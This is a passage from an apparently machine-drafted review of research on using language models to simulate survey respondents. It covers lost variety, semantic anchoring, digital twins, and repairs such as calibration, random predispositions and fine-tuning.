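A simulated public can have a realistic spread on every question and still contain too few kinds of people. To measure this, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For 15 questions, it comes to

> 15 / (1 + 14m)

where m is the average squared correlation between two different questions. If the questions are unrelated, the ratio is 15, and if they all move together, it is 1. Real people scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. Working backwards, the typical correlation between two questions was about 0.2 among people and between 0.36 and 0.38 in the simulations.

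Some of this drop comes from the missing individual variation, because people's idiosyncrasies weaken the correlations between their answers. Suchecki and Florès suggest that another cause is the models applying the same few values to many questions. Given half of a respondent's answers, the other half is easier to guess if the respondent is simulated than if they are real. This may also be why Kumagae and Kaneko found that simulated samples lack many combinations of answers that real people give.

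### Facts that sound like the question

Suchecki and Florès wanted to find out which facts the models relied on, so they had to divide the credit for a prediction among facts that overlap. Suppose that caring for nature explains 20% of the variation in some attitude on its own, education explains 10%, and the two together explain 24%. If nature is counted first, education adds only 4 points. If education is counted first, nature adds 14. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, so nature gets (20 + 14) / 2 = 17 points and education gets (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, which add up to 24. There are too many possible orders of 31 facts to try them all, so the researchers averaged over a random selection of orders.

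The results for two questions show the main pattern. The figures are shares of the part of the answers that the persona predicts.

| Question and fact | Real people | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility to reduce climate change: caring for nature | 24.9% | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| Government should reduce income differences: equal treatment | 14.1% | 47.6% | 67.0% |

Country was the best predictor of both attitudes among real people, but the models gave most of the weight to the value whose wording was closest to the question. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring.

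These shares understate the difference, because the predictable part of the variance is also larger in the simulations. Measured in units of human variance, caring for nature explains 0.054 of the variation in how responsible real people feel for the climate, compared with 0.251 in Gemini's simulated answers and 0.402 in GPT-5-mini's. A campaign planner who relied on GPT-5-mini would think that caring for nature matters about seven times as much as it does.

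Over the 15 questions, values accounted for 37% of the predictable part of people's answers, 53% of Gemini's and 70% of GPT-5-mini's, while country accounted for 32%, 14% and 9%. The models combined many facts but gave them the wrong weights. By one measure of concentration, the predictive credit was spread over the equivalent of about six equally important facts for people and between seven and eight for the models.

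When no value resembled the question, the models' answers depended on other facts. For confidence in one's own ability to take part in politics, years of education ranked first in both models and second among real people. On worry about climate change, caring for nature had almost the same share in Gemini as in people (47.6% and 47.5%), but it produced more variation in Gemini's answers than in people's.

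The layout of the prompt may have added to the effect. Suchecki and Florès always placed the 21 values directly before the question. Moving the values to the top would show how much of their influence comes from their position.

### Taking the leading facts away

Shapley shares show which facts are associated with the answers, but not how the answers would change without those facts. Suchecki and Florès therefore withheld the three facts with the largest shares for each question from 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's personas. They tried both deleting the lines and replacing the details with "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt itself affected the answers.

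| GPT-5-mini's answers | Total variation | Explained by the persona | Left over | Share giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.613 | 0.427 | 0.186 | 45% |
| Three facts deleted | 0.428 | 0.230 | 0.198 | 55% |
| Three facts "not recorded" | 0.420 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 55% |

When the added facts were removed, about half of the variation that the persona had explained disappeared. In a faithful simulation, the total would stay the same because, by the law of total variance, the left-over part would grow by as much as the explained part shrank. For example, a persona that no longer includes whether someone cares about nature should produce a wider range of answers. In GPT-5-mini, removing the facts reduced the explained part by 0.197 but increased the left-over part by only 0.012, so the model gave more people the same answer.

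GPT-5-mini also relied more heavily on the facts that remained. When it had the full persona, the other 28 facts could explain 0.184 of the variation in its answers. After the deletion, the same 28 explained 0.230, and a few of them accounted for more of it than a statistical redistribution would predict. This made up for 14% to 19% of what the three missing facts had contributed. In an earlier run, Suchecki and Florès removed the leading facts one at a time. After they removed the first, the second took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

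The results behind this average varied widely between questions. For life satisfaction, the three leading facts were how well the household gets by on its income, the person's health and their main activity. Deleting them cut the total variation to about a fifth of its previous level. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the persona explained more variation after its leading facts were deleted, and the new leading fact was how much the person likes trying new things.

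### What this means for issue covariates

In the global warming experiment, Lee and colleagues added facts about each person's relation to the issue, and the simulated respondents' belief in global warming was no longer nearly unanimous. In the masking test, Suchecki and Florès instead removed the most relevant facts, and the answers became more alike. Both results fit a model that gives two people different answers only when it has a relevant fact about them, and then relies too heavily on that fact.

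In the invented population where 73% believe a claim, adding caring about the issue as a covariate brings the simulated total closer to the truth but overstates how strongly caring predicts belief. Caring explains about 42% of the variation in real belief, but 100% of the variation in simulated belief under the likeliest-answer rule.

It is not known whether GPT-4 treated the three global warming covariates this way, though it simulated too many disbelievers, which would be consistent with that explanation. A researcher with the data could check by predicting the real and simulated answers from the same covariates and comparing the two R² values.

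Simulations with covariates are therefore least reliable for measuring how strongly those covariates shape opinion, which is what researchers most want to know about them. A simulation that includes how important an issue is to each person will probably produce a strong link between importance and opinion, however strong or weak that link is among real people.

### Five hundred answers per person

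If 31 facts miss most of what makes people differ, a longer record might capture it. A digital twin simulates one real person using such a record. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, whose plans the researchers had published in advance (preregistered), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered as their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

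| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale. Every method's score looks high on this measure, since even random answers score 0.629. The full record was not significantly more accurate than 14 facts.

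The correlation did improve, because the record helped the model rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins are in the right order.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no persona (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins are not individual enough, but even a model that perfectly predicted the average answer of people with the same persona would usually be closer to a generic answer than to a real person's, because most differences between people's answers are unpredictable.

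Part of the problem is the record itself. Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees on the full records and up to 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, and the correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as trees trained on about 180 people, even though they had not seen anyone's answers to the new questions. Because the trees' correlation stayed so low, a longer prompt of the same kind is unlikely to help much. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used raised accuracy much more, though on standard survey questions, so the kind of information may matter more than the amount.

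Peng and colleagues did not calculate how much of the twins' variation the persona explains. Suchecki and Florès cite a separate analysis by Florès, which found that twins built from the same records were easier to predict from a few profile facts than the real people were. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the commercial interest would, if anything, favor the opposite findings.

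### When the typical answer is enough

Many researchers are not interested in individuals. A company testing two slogans wants to know which one people prefer on average, and a survey team wants to know whether a question confuses older readers. If a model reliably gives the typical answer for each kind of person, the missing variation might not matter. Suchecki and Florès accept the missing variation when researchers use a model to explore the likely direction of a result, try out question wording, compare broad segments of the population or generate hypotheses to test on people.

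A case in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) supports the reply. The researchers reconstructed 12 classic experiments with twins of the panel that Peng and colleagues used. In one, they described the same choice in two ways, which moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. The twins would have given a useful answer to anyone who wanted only the direction and rough size of this framing effect. They gave no information about who would respond unusually (a correlation of 0.003 after removing the average effect).

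The other experiments were less encouraging. The twins' effect went in the right direction in seven of the 12, and even in those, it ranged from about an eighth to 4.5 times the size of the human effect. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They point out that a researcher would get about the same error by asking ten people.

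The average answers from Suchecki and Florès's models were also far from the human averages, by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's simulated Europeans rated other people as fairer than real Europeans do, by more than a full standard deviation. Once the researchers removed these shifts, the simulated answers were closer than real people's answers to the average for each persona, with a mean squared distance of 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.808 for real people. But this is an easy test, because giving all 14,000 personas the overall human average would score about 0.2, which is better than either model.

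The correlations are stronger evidence that the models track typical opinion. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the average for each persona and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. But a calculation from the results for each question indicates that the models also responded to the persona in ways that real people do not. Only about half of the variation that the persona produced in Gemini's answers, and two-fifths in GPT-5-mini's, followed the human pattern.

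Gemini made the differences between segments twice as large as they really are on trust in other people, but little more than a quarter of their real size on interest in politics. Comparisons between segments therefore need to be checked against real data on the same question.

Typical answers also do little to reduce the number of people a study has to interview. Statisticians can combine a small human sample with many simulated answers, but Wang and colleagues show that this reduces variance by at most about the square of the correlation between twin and person, after removing the average effect. The median correlation across their experiments was 0.028, which allows a reduction of less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.26, which is at best equivalent to interviewing 7% more people.

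## Attempts to restore realistic variety

A fix that restores realistic variety is also evidence of why the simulated people agreed too much. If the model always picks the most likely answer, adding randomness should help. If the model misestimates how opinion divides, correcting its totals should help. If the personas leave out whatever makes one Democrat differ from another, the remedy is to add such differences.

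### Opinions that fit together too well

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts from a fault that is visible only when answers to different questions are compared. A person's view of climate policy predicts their view of veterans' health care only weakly among real Americans, but much more strongly among simulated ones.

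The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. In the first, called the policy survey here, 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS). In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. The table compares the simulated answers with the real ones, and 1 would be a perfect match.

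| Model | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variance explained by party | Standard deviation within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, three surveys | 1.6–2.4 | 2.5–3.2 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B, three surveys | 2.0–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 0.56–0.63 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy survey only | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.41 |

This is another case of over-determination, with party as the dominant factor. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold a consistent set of views. In the simulated publics, nearly everyone appears to hold consistent views across issues.

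OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all 14 questions in a single reply, while the two open models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that the stronger model is worse.

### Randomness and contradiction

The usual remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the excess correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly.

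To measure this, they used test-retest reliability, the correlation between the answers that the same people give to the same question on two occasions. Most respondents to the policy survey had answered it again ten days later. For a persona, the researchers could calculate reliability from the model's answer probabilities:

> reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

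Adding random noise to simulated answers can make a bad simulation look good. Suppose opinions on taxes and veterans' care correlate at 0.3 among real people and at 0.6 among simulated ones. If noise makes up half the variance of each simulated answer, the correlation drops to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the real figure. But a persona's answers to the same question on two occasions then correlate at only 0.5.

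Similarly, the remedies tried with Qwen made its personas less reliable. Its ordinary personas had only 52% of human reliability on the policy survey, after researchers matched their answers to the survey's totals. A higher temperature lowered the figure to 34%, the best of five diversity instructions to 42%, and two kinds of backstory to 33% and 43%. In a simulated repeat of the survey, personas with these and similar remedies moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 15% to 18% of cases. Real people did so in only 8% of cases, even though some may have changed their minds in the ten days between surveys.

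The other two models were more consistent. Gemma's ordinary personas were about as reliable as people, and their reliability stayed above 80% of the human level under most remedies. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were at least as reliable as people whatever the prompt. Simulated people therefore don't always contradict themselves when asked again, but researchers should check reliability before crediting a remedy with realistic variety.

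### Drawing a personality at random

Bang and colleagues wanted differences between personas that would last from one answer to the next. Their method has four steps.

First, a random draw determines each persona's political engagement and values. A quarter of personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do. Each persona also rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important. Then, on each issue, the persona may be more liberal or more conservative than people who share its general politics. Highly engaged personas always take their side's usual position, while moderately engaged ones take it on 48% of issues and unengaged ones on 19%.

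One resulting persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than other liberals on climate, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

The second step is to ask the model each question and record the probability of every answer. The third is to sharpen those probabilities by raising them to a power of about 6.7. Because the personas already differ, sharpening mostly makes each persona answer more consistently, rather than making everyone in a group give the same answer.

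The last method is calibration, which adjusts the simulated answers to match a real survey's totals. Suppose 70% of simulated people agree with a statement, but only 40% of survey respondents do. Calibration keeps the "disagree" answers and changes a random three-sevenths of the "agree" answers to "disagree". The same rule applies to every persona, so one that was certain to agree now agrees 57% of the time. The total now matches the survey, and the personas keep their order from most to least likely to agree, but their answers are more random.

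Calibration can't restore realistic variety when every persona gives the same answer. If every persona believes in global warming but only 73% of survey respondents do, calibration gives each persona a 27% chance of disbelief. The total will come out at about 73%, but the disbelievers are selected purely at random, and a second run would produce different ones.

In their main tests, the researchers calibrated their own method and every competing method separately among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They took the totals from half of each survey's respondents and tested the results on the other half.

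### Results at equal reliability

Since noise can hide excess correlation, the fairest comparison is between methods with the same reliability. Bang and colleagues adjusted the temperature or sharpening of each method until its reliability was 90% of the human level. They then measured the correlation error:

> correlation error = √( Σ (simulated correlation − real correlation)² )

with the sum running over every pair of questions. The surveys have different numbers of questions, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

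| Survey and model | Two human samples | Random predispositions | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Policy survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six rows, although its small lead in the last row could be due to chance. It closed 18% to 66% of the gap between the best alternative and a second human sample. For the 14 questions of the policy survey, Qwen's typical error on a single correlation fell from about 0.23 to 0.17. For comparison, two human samples differ by about 0.12.

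When equal reliability was not required, several alternatives had correlation errors on Qwen that were equal to or slightly lower than the new method's. On the policy survey, however, their reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level, compared with 95% for the new method.

In control experiments, replacing the political characteristics with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error on the policy survey from 1.68 to 2.10, so a longer and more varied prompt isn't enough on its own. Removing only the departures on issues raised Qwen's error to 1.85 and Gemma's from 1.84 to 2.36.

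In the most revealing control, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and shifted the ordinary personas' answer probabilities arithmetically, using the same random draws of issue positions. At equal reliability, Qwen's error was 1.74, close to its 1.65 with the full method. Qwen's ordinary personas had apparently lacked only lasting differences between people with the same profile, and a formula could supply most of them. The same arithmetic hardly helped Gemma, whose error was 2.46, compared with 2.51 for ordinary personas and 1.70 for the full method. Gemma improved substantially only when the prompt gave the characteristics in words and the model could infer what they implied for each question.

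### What invented covariates cannot do

Unlike covariates, the added characteristics were not measured. The young Democrat's age, education, race and politics came from a real respondent, but a random number generator chose his views on taxes and banks, and the real man may have thought the opposite. In the global warming experiment, the covariates were facts about actual people, so they could help identify who disbelieved. Invented characteristics can make the pattern of disagreement more realistic, but they provide no information about who disagrees.

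They also build a theory of public opinion into the simulation. Engaged personas have consistent views because the researchers wrote them that way, so no one can use these personas to test whether engagement makes people's views consistent.

Researchers using this method need to know in advance which issues the survey will cover. When Bang and colleagues described each persona's departures on only three of the policy survey's five issues, opinions on the other two were still 1.53 times as correlated with the rest as in real life, hardly better than the 1.55 for ordinary personas. Describing a persona's unusual views on climate and banks did not make Qwen more likely to give that persona unusual views on taxes.

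GPT-6.1-Sol is a partial exception to the good results. With calibration to overall totals, the new method reduced its error on the policy survey to 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the nearest alternative. With calibration by party, a simple diversity instruction had a lower error (1.91) than the new method (2.22). GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated departure to every question on an issue, which made answers on the same issue twice as correlated as they should be. The researchers also couldn't sharpen its answers because they couldn't access its probabilities.

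With Gemma, the method made the personas too stable. They changed sides on the policy survey in 0.4% of cases, compared with 8% for real respondents. Personas also still overreacted to news stories. Reading a relevant story moved real people's views on spending by 0.10 standard deviations, but it moved Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

All three surveys concern American politics, where party is the main division. The method may need a different design in countries with many parties, or for opinions that have little to do with politics.

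### Correct totals, missing people

Calibration can also be used alone as a repair. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each real respondent is from the nearest simulated one. They corrected the six models' answer shares for every question within each demographic group. If wrong shares were the models' only fault, this should have lowered their distance ratio to 1, the score of a second human sample.

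| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Six models after calibration, average | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Calibration removed about two-fifths of the excess distance. The calibrated models did slightly better than a program that draws each answer separately, so the way they combined answers within one person had some value. But they still missed many real combinations of opinions.

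A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model, did better than every language model, calibrated or not. It draws correlated random scores for each simulated person, one per question, and converts them into answers so that the share of people giving each answer and the correlations between pairs of questions resemble the human data.

This comparison favours the copula, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they used for the test, and they treat it as a reference point rather than a competitor. A copula can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered. The copula and the calibrated models had the same information about the share of people giving each answer, so the copula's score shows that most of the remaining distance comes from how a person's answers to different questions are related.

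More randomness didn't help here either. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the ratio by at most 0.033 for any model and moved the simulated people further from any real person. Simulating more people helped, but slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least half a million simulated people for every 100 real ones to reach 1.

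### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on real people's answers, instead of correcting its answers afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the effect on variety by the chance that two independent answers from the same demographic group match. In three of four small models, this chance was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human figure before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, it was typically within 10% of the human figure for all four models on all three surveys.

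Too little training can reduce variety. The one model that began with nearly the right variety lost more than half of it on the GSS early in training, then recovered as the number of examples grew.

The success of fine-tuning is evidence that language models can give varied answers. Ziaei traced most of the loss of spread to supervised instruction tuning, but fine-tuning on survey answers is also supervised training, and it restores the spread. The content of the training examples therefore seems to matter more than the technique.

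A simulation can reproduce the right amount of variety and still get the opinions wrong. If 73% of people believe in global warming, two randomly chosen answers match 61% of the time. The same is true if 73% disbelieve.

### Training and new questions

Simulation is most useful for questions that no survey has asked, so the harder test is whether training on old questions improves answers to new ones. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions to estimate the answers of 22 American groups. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 from the GSS, which a different organisation runs.

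Training reduced the Wasserstein distance from the real answers by roughly a third to two-fifths on both sets. The best model, Llama 3 70B, went from 0.138 to 0.094 on the Pew questions. For comparison, a flat distribution scores 0.178 and a second human sample scores 0.031, about a third of the trained model's distance.

The training also made the models' estimates more responsive to the group specified. Llama 2 7B's estimates followed the real pattern of disagreement between education levels only after training, and they did so even for levels absent from the training data. Estimates for age groups also improved, although the training included no age groups. A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach 0.07. Their test covers group totals for one question at a time,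 so it doesn't show whether simulated individuals would hold realistic combinations of views.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that the gain from training on survey questions depends on the topic. Training a very small Llama model on questions about politics or COVID-19 greatly improved its answers about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies improved its answers about the social side of technology. Training on almost any topic helped at least a little with the others. But after this training, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge.

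Jo's experiment also helps separate two of the possible causes, overly concentrated answers and wrong estimates of what people think. Before training, the model's average distance from the surveys was 0.22. Jo then used the real answers to choose the best temperature for each question, which halved the distance to 0.11. Temperature can't change which answer ranks first, so perhaps half the error came from too much concentration and the rest from wrong estimates. Fine-tuning achieved a distance of 0.13 on new questions without access to their answers.

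Other tests on new questions are less encouraging. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* trained models on Suh and colleagues' training data, then had them answer two later Pew questions as individual people. The simulated averages were off by 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% without that training. Learning the opinions of groups described by one trait may not prepare a model to play a person described by 25 recorded facts.

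Training can also move error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models how important God is in the lives of people in China, Slovakia and the United States. For one group of middle-aged American men, 90% of the answers from the Polish model Bielik were 5 out of 10, while 37% of the real men chose 10. The researchers trained Bielik on the five groups it predicted worst, using their answers to other questions. Its error fell by 17%, and its predictions improved for all five groups. But the groups it predicted worst were American before training and all elderly Chinese afterwards. The training may have shifted Bielik's answers for everyone, not just for the five groups.

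### The human data each repair needs

A repair is worth less if it requires the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

| Repair | Human data it needs | Use on a question nobody has asked |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, diversity instructions, backstories | None | Possible, but may only add noise |
| Calibration | The share giving each answer to that question | None |
| Random predispositions | The same shares, preferably by party | Partial, if the issue is known |
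| Training on past surveys | Thousands of answers, or group results for many questions | Possible, with uneven gains |
| Correcting an average | About 100 answers to that question | None |
| Gaussian copula | Individuals' answers to all the questions | None |

Calibration adjusts simulated answers to match known totals, so it is useful only when a researcher already has those totals and wants to learn something else, such as how a new message might affect different people. Older totals may be good enough. When Bang and colleagues calibrated simulated answers to the 2024 GSS with totals from 2022, their method still had a lower correlation error than the alternatives at equal reliability (1.17 compared with 1.42 on Qwen). Without calibration, their method still did better than the alternatives on the policy survey with Qwen, but a backstory method did equally well with Gemma. They also needed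 individual answers from half of the policy survey to choose their method's settings.

A researcher who needs only an average can correct the simulated one with a few real answers. If 97% of simulated people believe in global warming, but the simulation overstates belief by 24 points among 100 people who have also answered for themselves, the corrected estimate is 73%. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 100 real answers reduced the average error to between 3% and 5% for every simulation method used. Most of the improvement came from the real answers, because the correction gave the simulated ones a weight of only about 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the simulation helped no more than interviewing 14% more people would have. The method corrects only the average and leaves the simulated individuals' answers unchanged.

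Researchers who can collect only a limited number of human answers have to divide them between training and correction. In that study's nutrition survey, with 1,000 human answers available, the error was lowest when 200 were used for training and 800 for correction.

Even a small pilot survey can be useful for training. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods data from the same 74 respondents to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, then simulated the other 1,392. The personas included covariates such as open-mindedness and exposure to information. Each person's score measured how well they told true claims from false ones. Simulated scores from a fine-tuned Qwen model with an added component for choosing among the fixed answers had a correlation of 0.37 with real people's scores, compared with 0.31 for the best prompt without pilot data.

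When the same Qwen model learned from the same 74 people but wrote its answers as text, the correlation was only 0.17, so the way a model gives its answer can matter as much as the human data behind it. Choi and colleagues also found that even their best method worked less well for some demographic groups. A pilot of 74 people contains very few members of any small group, and interviewing each person for two hours, as Park and colleagues did, would make covering such groups even more expensive.
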